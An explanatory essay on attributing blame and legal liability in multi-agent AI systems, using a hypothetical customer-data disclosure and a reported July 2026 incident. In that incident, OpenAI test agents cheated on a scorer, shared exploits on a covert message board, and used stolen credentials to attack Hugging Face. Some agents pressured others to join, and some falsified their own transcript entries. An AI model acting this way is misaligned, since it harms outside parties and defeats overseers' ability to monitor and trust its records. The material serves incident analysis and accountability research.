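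- **Several right answers:** with 100 agents, ten are faulty, and the top-ranked agent presumably only has to be one of them.
- **A clean division:** the simulation contains planted offenders and ordinary agents. In the customer-list case, four of the five agents neglected a duty, and none of them was there to cause trouble.

The simulation shows that attribution can be useful even when it is approximate. In one setting with ten agents and no planted offenders, the complete system reduced the violation rate from 52.0% to 41.1% by correcting the agents it identified as responsible. Without attribution, the rate stayed at 52.0%.

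### The single culprit and the customer list

Under the duties assumed in the previous section, event 3 is the earliest step whose correction would have prevented the disclosure. The coordinator is therefore the responsible agent under the Who&When rule, and is a sensible place to start repairs.

But the rule leaves out the mailer only because the mailer acted later, even though a consent check at event 7 would also have prevented the disclosure. Like the but-for test, the rule also leaves out both reviewers, although each broke the review rule and has a degree of responsibility of 1/2. If the reviewers had been the only agents that neglected a duty, no single correction would have prevented the breach, and the rule would not have identified any responsible agent.

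The definition in TraceElephant gives different answers, which also depend on the mailer's duties:

| Rule | If the mailer must check consent | If the mailer needs only an order and one approval |
|---|---|---|
| Earliest sufficient correction | Event 3, coordinator | Event 3, coordinator |
| First inevitable step | Event 7, mailer | Event 5, first reviewer |

In the last cell, the first approval makes the disclosure inevitable, assuming the coordinator doesn't correct its order. The two reviewers did the same thing at the same time, and the second would have been the responsible agent instead if it had finished a moment earlier.

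A company that acted only on the coordinator's error would fix the missing warning and keep two reviewers that don't open files. The next disclosure might begin with a data agent that gives no warning, and no later agent would catch it. A more useful report would list every step that would have prevented the breach if corrected alone, every set of steps that would have prevented it if corrected together, and every agent that broke a rule of its own.

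### Failing a task and breaking a rule

Who&When, TraceElephant and TracerTraj contain only failed tasks. The customer-list run would not qualify for any of them, because it succeeded: the partner firm asked for a list and received it. Success and compliance are independent of each other:

| | Complies with the consent rule | Breaks the consent rule |
|---|---|---|
| Task succeeds | The partner receives the 4,600 permitted records | The partner receives all 5,000 records |
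| Task fails | The mailer refuses to send anything | The mailer sends all 5,000 records to the wrong firm |

A tool that looks for the cause of task failure can wrongly identify an agent that obeyed the rules as the one at fault. Suppose the mailer had checked consent and refused to send the list. The task would have failed, and the earliest step that could have been changed to make it succeed might be the refusal, or even the data agent's warning. A company that retrained its agents on such labels would teach them to disclose the records. In MAC-Bench, the hierarchy of agents that completed the most tasks also had by far the lowest compliance, so a method that examines only failed tasks would miss many of the runs in which agents broke the rules.

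Counterfactual replay can handle violations if a monitor for the rule replaces the test of task success. Shah's method already accepts any outcome that a program can score, including a data leak or a wrongful refund. The company would run the check separately for each rule, because one log can contain several violations with different causes. For the consent rule, it would correct event 3 and count how often the 400 records still leave. For the review rule, it would not need to rerun the mailing, because each reviewer broke the rule by its own approval, whatever happened next. For the reporting rule, it would insert a report from whichever agent had the duty to send one.

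Violations may also be harder to trace than failed tasks. Many benchmark tasks have a known correct answer, and in TraceElephant, withholding that answer lowered accuracy from 65.9% to 59.1% in identifying the responsible agent and from 30.3% to 26.1% in identifying the step. A disclosure has no known answer to check against, the monitor that reports it may be wrong, and a careless step may look the same in lawful and unlawful runs. Pakhomov and Nijkamp cite a study of multi-agent failures in which faulty verification was also common in successful runs. If the company's reviewers routinely approve files without opening them, most of those mailings will be harmless. Comparing logs won't show whether the habit contributed to this disclosure, but rerunning the afternoon with reviewers that open the file would.

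## The July 2026 OpenAI incident as a test of attribution

In July 2026, investigators had to reconstruct a real breach involving about 700 agents, compared with five agents and one afternoon of messages in the customer-list case. OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a cybersecurity test in which an agent has to break into a target program through one specified flaw and retrieve a piece of data, called a flag, as proof. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents and meant each to work alone. However, about 1,200 of them began leaving one another messages on an internal server that supplied software packages, and about 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets. According to OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*, the agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's production workers and downloaded four private code repositories.

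*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) gives the most detailed account of who did what. Wijk and Cotra work for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI systems, and Greenblatt works for Redwood Research, an AI safety group. They found that the agents were mainly trying to cheat on the test. Within hours of setting up the board, the agents had worked out how to compute the flag for any task, but they expected an automated scorer to read their logs and reject a flag obtained by cheating. Most seem to have attacked Hugging Face to find out how the scorer worked. As far as the investigators could tell, OpenAI's scorer never made this check, so the agents could have passed by submitting the flags they already had.

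### Tracing messages to agents

The investigators worked from two records. The first was a copy of the main message board, with 1.2 million entries. Most were fragments, because agents had split files into hundreds or thousands of pieces to post them. The reassembled entries came to over 70,000 messages and files. The second was a set of about 1,300 transcripts, each containing one agent's actions and written reasoning.

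The names on the board were weak evidence of authorship, since agents chose their own and anyone could post under any name. The investigators therefore searched the transcripts for the action that had written a given message and for the agents that had read it. This confirmed that a name usually belonged to a single agent. After one agent accidentally posted as another on July 13, at least 19 agents published public keys and signed a total of 429 messages, but nothing tied a key to a particular agent.

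To estimate how much their transcripts were missing, the investigators tried to trace a random sample of 100 messages. They traced 93 to the exact action that produced them and another six only to an agent. From this they conclude that the agents in their transcripts wrote well over 95% of the messages, and that the transcripts cover a bit over 90% of the activity on the board. The first figure is slightly overstated, because with 99 successes in 100 the 95% confidence interval starts at about 95%. Because the sample was of messages rather than agents, an agent that read the board, joined the attack and posted almost nothing would also hardly affect the result.

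The investigators spent six days at OpenAI and couldn't read all the transcripts in that time, as many ran to millions of tokens. They had a language model, GPT-5.6 Sol, do most of the reading, using about $400,000 of computing credits. It searched every transcript for twelve kinds of behaviour, and the figure of 700 attackers comes from one of these searches. It also picked out the most important messages each agent wrote and read, and a second model sorted them by project. The second model couldn't reliably distinguish attempts to falsify logs from attempts to trick the scorer, so the investigators merged the two categories.

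### The roles that emerged

OpenAI had assigned no roles, but the transcripts show a division of labour:

| Role | What the agent or agents did |
|---|---|
| Founder | Set up the main board on July 8 to ask for help with an impossible task, and later raised the idea of looking for Hugging Face credentials |
| Coordinator | Took over the founder's notes on July 9 and gave out hundreds of assignments |
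| Finder of the credentials | Found working credentials on July 10, and the next day found a way to make Hugging Face's servers disclose data |
| Leader of the attack | First ran its own code on those servers on July 11, then directed other agents |
| Recruits | Left other projects to join the attack, or risked their own tasks in experiments for the group |
| Abstainers | At least one agent called the attack malicious and refused to take part |

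The coordinator appointed recruiters, which looked for agents with little computing budget left and pressed them to run experiments likely to ruin their own chances of passing. When one agent hesitated, a recruiter told it that it had nothing to lose, because it had already seen its flag and the scorer would reject it, and that the result could save hundreds of others. The agent's written reasoning suggests that it went ahead, but the investigators did not confirm this.

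These roles don't divide the agents neatly into guilty and innocent. The agent that found the credentials also vetoed a plan to email a dataset's owner for access, because it considered this social engineering. Another agent stopped short of deleting or rebooting Hugging Face's machines but kept using stolen credentials.

The roles also do not necessarily reflect different dispositions. About 95% of the agents in the attack were copies of one unreleased research model, and the rest were copies of GPT-5.6 Sol. The founder and the coordinator even had the same task. The founder handed over its work because the coordinator had a much larger budget. Someone looking for a ringleader would therefore probably find the copy whose budget let it run longest.

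### How much influence did the coordinator have?

While it was active, the coordinator sent about 10% of all assignments on the board. Its share was closer to 20% on July 9 and had fallen to about 5% by July 11. Agents that received its assignments often passed parts of them on. In a random sample of 30 agents, nine had received work that originated with the coordinator. Because the sample was small, the true share could be anywhere from 17% to 48%.

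The coordinator had a lot of influence over the board but much less over the breach. Most of its assignments concerned ways of tricking the scorer. It gave some orders during the attack on Hugging Face but was not one of the main organisers, and it seems to have stopped pursuing the attack when this turned up nothing useful for its own plan. Counting all its assignments would therefore overstate its part in the attack.

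Most agents needed little persuasion. Of 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours before the attack began, over 90% joined, though some may have taken part only briefly. Wijk and colleagues had a model label the reasons given by 100 agents that joined in the busiest hour. An agent could have several:

| Reason | Agents |
|---|---|
| Information about the scorer, or access to it | 97 |
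| Solutions or other agents' logs | 89 |
| An assignment or a division of labour | 25 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

The investigators didn't have time to check these labels carefully. If they are roughly right, three quarters of the agents joined without an assignment. One agent acknowledged that the attack was out of scope and then wrote: "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue."

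The 90% figure can't show that the board caused ordinary agents to join the attack, because the transcripts cover only agents that used the board, leaving no comparison group. Agents with impossible tasks were more likely to look for ways to cheat, which could explain both why they found the board and why they joined the attack.

The but-for test works badly here too. If the founder had never posted, the agents could have used another board that had been running for about five hours. If the agent that found the credentials had missed them, another might well have found some, since OpenAI's agents had already found exposed Hugging Face credentials in May. Removing any one agent would probably have made little difference, so by this test perhaps no agent caused the breach. This is the problem of the two careless reviewers on a much larger scale. Methods for identifying a single culprit are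 unreliable even on far shorter benchmark logs, and would suit this case even less.

### Gaps, false entries and unreliable readers

Most of the transcripts are missing a small part of the agent's activity. Some end early, and others lost a stretch when the agent's computing environment reset to an earlier state. A reset also erased the agent's memory of that stretch, and one agent wrote about finding messages it couldn't remember sending. Agents also communicated outside the main board, including through files on external services, though the investigators think this was a small minority of the traffic.

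The transcripts gave no times for individual actions. The investigators estimated them from timestamps that agents happened to see, such as the date in a web server's reply. They tested the method by hiding about 139,000 known times and estimating each from its neighbours. Half the estimates were within about 12 seconds and 99.8% within five minutes, but the worst was about nine hours off. Known times tend to cluster, so the test is weak evidence of accuracy over long stretches without one. The reconstruction is good enough to show that the credentials came before the attack, but it is much weaker evidence of which of two agents had an idea first.

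At least 96 transcripts, about 7%, contained entries that agents had deliberately falsified. The investigators found only small and obvious tests, but they can't rule out better forgeries. Tamper-evident logs would not have solved this, because the entries were false when they were written. In October 2026, METR argued that companies should treat the tools they use to observe agents as security-critical infrastructure.

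The analysis agents were also unreliable readers. One left a large amount of data out of a draft chart, and another invented differences between two sets of transcripts. They tended to adopt the viewpoint of the agents they were reviewing. In one case, an agent had used stolen credentials to submit malicious code to Hugging Face under a harmless-sounding description. The analysis agent that reported this didn't make clear that the submission was deceptive. A second analysis agent suggested that the first had overstated the problem, because the submitting agent had approval from the board, meaning the other attackers.

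Using GPT-5.6 Sol as the reader made this worse, because it was one of the two models in the attack. Wijk and colleagues noticed no lies in its analysis but aren't confident they would have caught any. They think a careful person with enough time would have avoided most of its errors, though no team of three could have read the material in six days. A model from another developer would at least have been a useful check.

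### The dispute over access

OpenAI set the terms of the investigation, which covered June 26 to July 13. Almost all the evidence dated from July 7 or later. The investigation addressed seven agreed questions. They did not cover how the behaviour arose in training, whether it was part of a wider pattern, or how well OpenAI's safeguards and its own inquiry had worked. OpenAI could also remove any non-public information from the text.

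Critics objected that an investigation is not independent when the company being investigated chooses the dates and questions, edits the result and decides whether the investigators can return. Heidy Khlaaf, a former OpenAI employee and now chief scientist at the AI Now Institute, a policy research group, said that if outsiders can get access to nuclear and aircraft systems, they can get access to AI companies too.

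The investigators had conceded part of this in their report, writing that concern about discouraging AI companies from inviting outsiders in after future incidents had affected their judgment calls during editing and redaction. They still stand by their findings. They took no payment apart from the computing credits, and they state that, except where noted, OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions.

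The history of the data supports both sides. OpenAI originally planned a two-day visit for the investigators. It first supplied roughly 285 transcripts, selected by searching for signs of the intrusion, but these contained only about 30% of the relevant activity. After the investigators pointed out the gap, OpenAI invited them back twice and provided a far more complete set. They did not learn until the third visit that agents had successfully falsified entries. OpenAI deserves credit for giving them more access, but if it had kept to the original plan, the public would have had a much less accurate account.

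No law required OpenAI to do more, and Platformer notes that it didn't have to publish even this level of detail. The agreed dates excluded the agents' later intrusion into OpenAI's own systems, and in September Fortune (2026) reported on yet another message board, which OpenAI's agents had run on a hijacked German wiki.

### Causes in training

Within those dates, the record usually shows which agent posted a message, and often which agents acted on it, but it can't show why so many copies of a model were willing to attack another company.

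The obvious test would be to rerun the agents with one thing changed, such as a solvable task or no message board. The investigators couldn't do this because they had no access to the research model, which OpenAI had deactivated after the incident. OpenAI said that its own researchers couldn't use it either. Before the investigation began, METR had said that a full inquiry would need the ability to run the models, access to training data, and ideally ablation tests, in which researchers remove part of the training data and see whether the behaviour changes (The Decoder, *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*).

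OpenAI had trained the research model to be persistent and to collaborate with other agents. Part of that training took place while an earlier message board, also unintended, was in use, so the training may have rewarded agents for relying on one. An OpenAI researcher also told the investigators that training in collaboration might explain why agents treated requests from strangers on the board as instructions. Both hypotheses are reasonable, but nobody outside the company has tested them.

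### OpenAI's share

The agents' conduct was only part of the cause, because OpenAI built the environment they worked in. ExploitGym estimates that 30–40% of its targets can't be broken through the specified flaw. This was unintended, but the agents that started looking for ways to cheat usually had such a task. Although OpenAI meant to isolate the agents, it connected them all to the same package server.

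There were warnings, too. By OpenAI's own account:

1. In mid-May, agents in training began leaving notes for one another on the package server, using a password that OpenAI had given to all of them.
2. Around May 26, an internal team saw an agent using the message board and getting forbidden access to the internet.
3. On June 27, a security alert led staff to an ExploitGym run that was using the server as a message board. The staff on call advised that there was no need to stop it.
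4. On July 4, the agents' traffic crashed the server. Over the next two days OpenAI took it offline, removed the shared password from new runs and blocked the weaknesses it knew about.
5. On July 7 the tests resumed, and the next day agents built a new board by a different method.

OpenAI adds that on July 5 and 6 the leaders responsible for incident response didn't know about the message board or its significance. The people who had seen the board were not the ones who could have kept the tests switched off, and, as in the customer-list case, the warning didn't reach those who needed it.

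OpenAI's decisions are also better candidates for a but-for cause than anything a single agent did. Correcting one agent would have left hundreds of others, whereas separating the agents on the server would have affected all of them. Separation might not have been enough, since agents also exchanged files through outside services, but they reached the internet mainly through the same server. After the incident, OpenAI removed the server from this research environment.

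Khlaaf goes further, arguing in an interview on the AI Now Institute's site that talk of rogue agents credits the models with an autonomy and intent they don't have, and so helps OpenAI escape responsibility for neglecting basic engineering. The chronology supports her point about the engineering. But tracing the agents' conduct doesn't have to excuse the company, because responsibility isn't a fixed total to be divided. A finding that hundreds of agents knew the attack was out of scope doesn't reduce OpenAI's responsibility, and it gives the company a reason to change how it trains models as well as how it isolates them.

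How much blame OpenAI deserves depends on what its staff knew and when, and the agents' messages contain little evidence about that. The chronology comes from OpenAI itself, which brought in the security firm CrowdStrike to help validate key findings. Wijk and colleagues did not see OpenAI's report before publication, and checking it was outside their remit. Better evidence would have to come from internal messages and testimony, which may emerge from California's November lawsuit against OpenAI.

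## Which person or company answers in law

California is suing OpenAI rather than the 700 agents that joined the attack because an AI agent isn't a legal person. It can't own money, pay damages or appear in court. Identifying the responsible agent is therefore only a step towards finding out who has to answer for its conduct. That could be the company that developed or deployed the agent, the user who gave it a task, or the principal (the person or company on whose behalf it acted).

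In 2024 a tribunal in British Columbia held Air Canada liable for negligent misrepresentation because its website chatbot had wrongly told a passenger that he could claim a bereavement discount after his flight. The airline had argued, in effect, that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. The tribunal rejected this because a company is responsible for all the information on its website.

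### From agents to companies

If one company runs all five agents in the customer-list case, it answers to its customers whichever agent made the decisive error. Attribution then matters mainly for repairs and for claims against the company's suppliers.

It matters more if the agents belong to different companies. Suppose the original company runs only the data agent and the coordinator, a review firm runs the two reviewers, and a mailing firm runs the mailer:

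| Agent | One operator | Three operators | What could shift responsibility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data agent | The company | The company | An outside supplier's consent database was wrong |
| Coordinator | The company | The company | A vendor's software cut the warning before the model received it |
| Reviewers | The company | The review firm | The contract didn't require anyone to open the file |
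| Mailer | The company | The mailing firm | The contract left consent checks to the company |

The developer of the underlying language model could also be liable. A claimant would have to show that the model was defective or that its developer had been careless, and one omitted warning is weak evidence of either.

Under the GDPR, the original company would probably be the controller, which decides why and how to use the data. The other two would be processors, which handle data on its instructions. A controller is liable for damage from any unlawful processing it takes part in. A processor is liable only if it breaks one of the GDPR's duties for processors or fails to follow the controller's lawful instructions. The mailing firm followed an order that contained no warning, so it has a good defence unless its contract required it to check consent.

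### What a claimant has to prove

The main routes to liability require different evidence:

| Route | What someone must prove | Useful records |
|---|---|---|
| Negligence | A duty of care, a breach of it, and damage that the breach caused | Event 2, earlier approvals of unopened files, test results, alarms that staff received |
| Product liability | A defect, damage, and a causal link between them | Software versions, the exact text of model calls, reruns |
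| Vicarious liability | A wrong that an employee committed in the course of the job | Who wrote the agents' instructions or switched off a check |
| Joint and several liability | That each defendant is liable for the same damage | Signed messages and receipts at each handoff |
| Data-protection fine | An infringement, and at least negligence | Events 2 and 7, the purpose of the mailing, its lawful basis |

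**Negligence** concerns what people did or failed to do. If the log shows that the reviewers approved their last 200 files without opening any, and nobody at the company noticed, that is better evidence of negligence than event 5 alone. In 2025, the European Commission withdrew a proposal for EU-wide rules on negligence claims involving AI, so these claims still depend on national law.

The 400 customers would more likely sue under the GDPR itself, which allows compensation for distress as well as financial loss. They would have to prove an infringement, actual damage and a link between the two. The company would then have to prove that it was not in any way responsible. In 2024 the EU's Court of Justice held that a controller can't escape liability merely by showing that someone acting under its authority made the mistake. Blaming a program would probably fail too.

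**Product liability** doesn't require fault. The EU's Product Liability Directive, Directive (EU) 2024/2853, treats software as a product and covers products that go on the market after 9 December 2026. If a claimant presents a plausible case, the court can order the defendant to disclose relevant evidence it holds. If the defendant refuses, the court presumes that the product was defective. The court can also presume a defect or a causal link if technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and the claimant has shown that the defect or link is likely. The defendant can rebut all these presumptions.

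These rules would help people injured by a chain of agents, but not the 400 customers. The directive covers death, injury, damage to property, and the loss of data not used professionally, and its preamble excludes claims based on a privacy infringement alone. The disclosure rule applies only to evidence the defendant has, so a company that never kept a log has nothing to disclose. The claimant would then have to rely on the presumption for complex cases.

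In a post on the Berkeley Technology Law Journal's blog, Srinivasan points out that product liability law assumes a manufacturer chose its components in advance, whereas a coordinator may pick other companies' agents while it runs. The EU directive partly covers this situation. It makes a manufacturer liable for a defective component that someone else connects to its product, provided the manufacturer authorised or consented to the connection. According to the preamble, merely making a connection technically possible isn't consent. The rule could therefore reward less careful design, because a vendor whose coordinator chooses from a catalogue of agents the vendor has approved may be liable for defects in those agents, while a vendor whose coordinator can contact any agent on the internet may not be.

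**Vicarious liability** makes an employer liable for its employees' wrongs, but an AI agent isn't an employee. The American Law Institute's *Restatement of the Law Third, Agency* treats a computer program as an instrument of whoever uses it. A company is therefore liable for its AI agents' actions as if they were its own. Vicarious liability matters mainly for the actions of staff, such as an engineer who disabled a consent check.

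Srinivasan argues that this approach fails when agents delegate to other companies' agents, because nobody authorised the specific chain. This is less of a problem in the customer list example, because each company can answer for its own agent. It becomes serious when a customer wants the original company to pay for the failure of an unrelated company's agent that its coordinator chose.

**Joint and several liability** lets a claimant recover the whole loss from any one of several liable parties. That party can then recover the others' shares from them. Under the GDPR, this applies to every controller and processor responsible for the damage. If each of the 400 customers was owed €100, and the company and the review firm were both liable, the customers could collect all €40,000 from the review firm. California applies this rule to economic losses, but for losses such as distress, each defendant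 pays only in proportion to its own fault. Attribution therefore matters more to a Californian claimant with that kind of loss, who can't recover a defendant's share from the others if that defendant can't pay.

Fines under the GDPR can reach €20 million or 4% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, for processing data without a lawful basis. The ceiling for failing to notify a breach is half that. In 2023 the Court of Justice held that an authority must establish intent or negligence but doesn't have to identify the employee responsible, so presumably it doesn't have to identify the agent either. The company must also be able to demonstrate its compliance, so a log that doesn't record the purpose of the mailing would weaken the company's case more than the authority's.

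### EU duties to log and report

The AI Act contains duties to log and report, but most of them don't apply yet. Article 12 requires high-risk AI systems to record events automatically, so that people can identify risks and monitor how the system operates. Under Article 26, deployers must assign competent people to oversee such a system and keep its logs for at least six months. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed both articles from August 2026:

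| Duty | Who has it | Applies from |
|---|---|---|
| Build in automatic logs | Providers of high-risk systems | 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as hiring; 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products |
| Oversee the system and keep its logs | Deployers of high-risk systems | The same dates |
| Report serious incidents | Providers of high-risk systems | In practice, probably the same dates |
| Report serious incidents | Providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk | 2 August 2025 |

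The reporting duty for high-risk systems in the third row took effect in August 2026, but the rules that define those systems don't apply until December 2027. A system that goes on the market before these rules apply to it is also generally exempt until its design changes significantly.

The delay was partly because the technical standards weren't ready. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025) timeline, updated in October 2026, the standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. They have since published one standard, on quality management, and are still developing the others. Companies therefore have little official guidance on how detailed a log must be.

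The customer-list case would probably fall outside these duties even after 2027. The high-risk uses on the European Commission's *AI Act* page include scoring exams, sorting CVs and assessing credit, but not sending customer data to a partner. If the same agents were sorting job applications, the duties would apply. Draft guidelines from May 2026 would treat agents that jointly serve one high-risk purpose as a single system, so a company couldn't avoid the rules by splitting the work among agents. Nugteren points out in *Operationalizing the EU AI Act for Multi-Agent AI Systems* that this approach doesn't cover separately controlled agents that cause harm together when none of them serves a high-risk purpose.

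Under Article 73, the provider of a high-risk system must report a serious incident within 15 days of becoming aware of it. The limit is 10 days for a death, and 2 days for a widespread infringement or a serious disruption of critical infrastructure. The provider must then investigate, but it must tell the authorities before altering the system in a way that could affect later analysis of the causes. A company that retrained its coordinator before telling them could break this rule, but rerunning a copy of the coordinator should be allowed.

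These reports could still give an authority an incomplete account. Nugteren notes that model providers report to the EU's AI Office, while providers of high-risk systems report to national authorities, and each provider can describe only what its own logs contain. In the three-company version of the mailing, one report might include the warning and another might include the order without the warning. The Digital Omnibus moves oversight of some systems built by a model's own developer to the AI Office, which can order their operators to preserve data and explain how the systems work. This helps more when one company makes both the model and the agents than when the agents come from several companies.

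The required logs may also omit the most important events. *EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap* argues that records of inputs, outputs and tool calls aren't enough for high-risk work that people and AI do together, because many failures come from unclear roles, poor delegation or oversight that nobody exercised. The AI Act sets minimum log contents only for remote biometric identification systems, whose logs must identify the people who verified a match. Article 12 doesn't mention messages between agents.

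### California and Singapore

California bars the argument that Air Canada tried. Under AB 316, in force since 1 January 2026, a defendant that developed, modified or used an AI system can't defend itself by claiming that the AI caused the harm autonomously. The defendant can still dispute causation and foreseeability, and can present evidence that other people or companies were at fault. The mailing firm could therefore argue that the coordinator's operator withheld the warning, but it couldn't argue that the mailer acted on its own.

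When three companies' agents interact, all three companies probably lose the defence, because the law's wording covers every defendant that developed, modified or used the AI. Srinivasan objects that the law doesn't specify which company loses it. The law does leave open how to divide the damages among them.

Singapore has instead issued voluntary guidance that creates no new liability. Its Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI, launched in January 2026, advises organisations to limit in advance what agents can do, make people meaningfully accountable, put technical controls in place, and help users act responsibly. It also warns that one agent's mistake can quickly spread to others. A claimant might cite the framework as evidence of what a careful company would have done, but a court would not have to accept that.

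### California's suit against OpenAI

California's lawsuit over the Hugging Face attack may show how a court treats a company whose agents broke the rules in large numbers. *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026) reports that Attorney General Rob Bonta filed the suit on November 16, 2026. The suit alleges that OpenAI knowingly developed advanced models without the necessary safeguards, which endangered the public and made the company a public nuisance under state law, and that its safety promises were deceptive. California wants a judge to order changes to OpenAI's practices and make it give up any profits from practices the state considers risky.

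California, which is suing OpenAI, calls the attack "entirely foreseeable" (Huo 2026, *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks*). At a press conference, Attorney General Bonta said it was one of 80 known incidents and rejected the idea that "we can pass off the blame to machines" (Wells 2026, *California AG Accuses OpenAI of Misleading and Endangering the Public*).

OpenAI replied that the suit appears to single it out over a problem every major AI lab has identified. Its spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, said the company had published technical and independent reports since the incident, strengthened its safeguards and created a framework for identifying agents that act against its instructions or goals. No court has yet ruled on the allegations.

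The state's case concerns how OpenAI built, tested and contained its models, and doesn't depend on which agent found the credentials or led the attack. The most important evidence is therefore probably what OpenAI's staff knew. In a 2017 case about lead paint, a California appeals court upheld public-nuisance liability for manufacturers that had promoted the paint for use in homes despite knowing it was dangerous. If a court required similar knowledge here, both sides could use OpenAI's chronology, because warnings had reached some staff before the attack but reportedly not the leaders responsible for incident response.

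OpenAI's point about other labs could also help either side. It suggests that OpenAI was no more careless than its competitors, but it also makes it hard to argue that the problem was unforeseeable, because every lab has identified it.

### Proposals for chains of agents

Srinivasan would begin with a duty to log every handoff between agents, recording which agent acted, who developed it, what instructions it received and what it produced. Each agent would also need a verifiable identity. Nugteren also proposes verifiable identifiers, along with joint investigations across companies. The best argument for these measures is that other liability rules work poorly without them. They would also close the gap in the Product Liability Directive, because a company could no longer benefit from not keeping a log. The objections are that full logs are expensive, contain personal data and trade secrets,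 and can be false, as the OpenAI incident showed.

Nugteren supports the case for new rules with *Adversaries Can Misuse Combinations of Safe Models* (Jones, Dragan and Steinhardt, 2024), in which the language models Claude 3 Opus and Llama 2 70B together produced vulnerable software in 43% of cases, compared with under 3% when each worked separately. But that study was about people who combine models deliberately, and such a case has an obvious defendant. The 2010 Flash Crash, in which trading programs briefly wiped out nearly $1 trillion in market value, is a better example of harm from systems that each worked as intended.

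**Liability for the orchestrator.** Srinivasan suggests presuming that the developer of the orchestrating agent is mainly responsible unless the developer proves otherwise. The orchestrator chooses the other agents and handles most of the messages, so its developer is well placed to add checks, and victims would know whom to sue. In the customer-list case, the presumption would also lead to the right agent. The presumption would be unfair if the data agent had given no warning, though the developer could use signed messages to rebut it. A more basic problem is that the developer may have sold the orchestrator to another company, which wrote the agent's instructions and decided that one approval was enough. Presuming that the operator is responsible would fit that case better. Neither presumption would have added much in the OpenAI incident, where the coordinator emerged from agents that one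 company already controlled.

Shared liability by default would make every company in the chain liable for the whole loss. The 400 customers would not have to work out what happened among five agents, and the companies, which have the logs, are better able to settle the shares among themselves. But a small firm that contributed almost nothing to a disaster could have to pay for all of it, and might never recover the money from an insolvent partner. Careful firms might then refuse to let their agents work with strangers' agents. Proportional liability, another of Srinivasan's options, protects these firms but leaves the victims to bear an insolvent company's share.

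Compulsory insurance, like that for cars, could pay victims even when nobody can identify the responsible agent. Insurers could also charge less to companies that keep good logs, which would encourage logging without a new regulator. But thousands of companies may use the same model, so one flaw could cause claims from all of them at once. Some insurers are already trying to limit their exposure. Since January 2026, US insurers have been able to use standard optional clauses from Verisk, an insurance data company, to exclude generative AI from general liability policies.

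### Blame on the nearest human

Any of these rules could lead a company to put a person at the end of the chain mainly to take the blame. Elish (2019) calls such a person a "moral crumple zone", because they absorb the impact of a failure they had little power to prevent. In 2018 a self-driving Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Arizona. Prosecutors found no basis for criminal charges against Uber, but charged the safety driver, who pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023. The charge had some basis, because the driver had been watching a screen instead of the road, but investigators also criticised Uber's safety culture and its supervision of drivers.

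The company could do the same by having an employee click "approve" before each mailing. If the employee has ten seconds per file and never sees the data agent's warning, the click is poor evidence of oversight and even poorer evidence of fault. The IAPP's *EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss* says that evidence of oversight includes a named reviewer, that person's authority to decide, what triggers an intervention, and how to escalate a problem. The log should also record what the reviewer saw and how long they had, because otherwise it would name the employee but not the manager who set the ten-second limit.

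### Could a causal score divide the damages?

Suppose a court holds all three companies liable and has to divide the €40,000 among them. If it used the agents' Shapley shares under the duties assumed earlier, the original company and the mailing firm would each pay 5/12 and the review firm would pay 2/12.

But those shares treat each agent as a separate player, whereas the court is dividing damages among companies. Any of the three could have prevented the breach by making its own agents do their duty. If the companies are the players, each therefore has a share of 1/3:

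| Company | Agents as players | Companies as players |
|---|---|---|
| Original company | €16,667 | €13,333 |
| Mailing firm | €16,667 | €13,333 |
| Review firm | €6,667 | €13,333 |

The review firm's share doubles although nothing about the breach has changed. Counting agents also gives a firm an incentive to add careless reviewers. If it has *n* of them, any one of which can approve the file, their combined share is 2/((*n* + 1)(*n* + 2)). The firm would pay 1/3 of the damages with one careless reviewer but only 1/66 with ten. It is therefore better to treat companies, rather than agents, as the players when a court divides damages.

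Courts also consider more than causation. English law, for example, requires a contribution that is "just and equitable" given each party's responsibility for the damage, so a judge can consider how blameworthy each party was. A Shapley share leaves out blame, which depends on duties that the court, rather than an expert, must decide.

In US federal courts, an expert's opinion has to satisfy Rule 702 of the Federal Rules of Evidence. The party offering it must show that, more likely than not, it will help the court, rests on sufficient facts, comes from reliable methods and applies them reliably to the case. Since *Daubert*, a 1993 Supreme Court decision, judges have also considered questions like those below. The answers differ for rerunning the agents and for calculating a share:

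| Question | Rerun with the warning restored | Shapley share |
|---|---|---|
| Can anyone test it? | Yes, if the original state survives | Only the facts behind the formula |
| Is the error rate known? | An expert can estimate it from repeated runs | No, because there is no observable true share |
| Do standards control its use? | Not yet | Not for legal fault |
| Do experts generally accept it? | The principle, but not yet for language-model agents | As mathematics, but not as a measure of fault |

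A rerun could therefore be useful evidence of whether passing on the warning would have prevented the disclosure, provided the expert reports the number of runs and how closely the restored system matched the original. A language model's opinion about which agent was responsible is much weaker evidence, given the error rates on the Who&When benchmark. Human labels aren't fully reliable either. Nugteren reports that the experts who labelled that benchmark needed more than 30 hours and marked 15–30% of cases as uncertain.

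California's state courts also exclude speculative expert opinions, and they require new scientific techniques to be generally accepted in their field. The EU has no common test for expert evidence, and judges in many member states appoint the expert. That could work well here, because a neutral expert could calculate the shares under each side's version of the duties and leave the judge to decide which version is right.

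The three companies could also agree on the duties and a formula in their contracts before anything goes wrong, which would leave them much less to argue about among themselves. The agreement wouldn't bind the 400 customers, who could still claim the full amount from any company liable to them.
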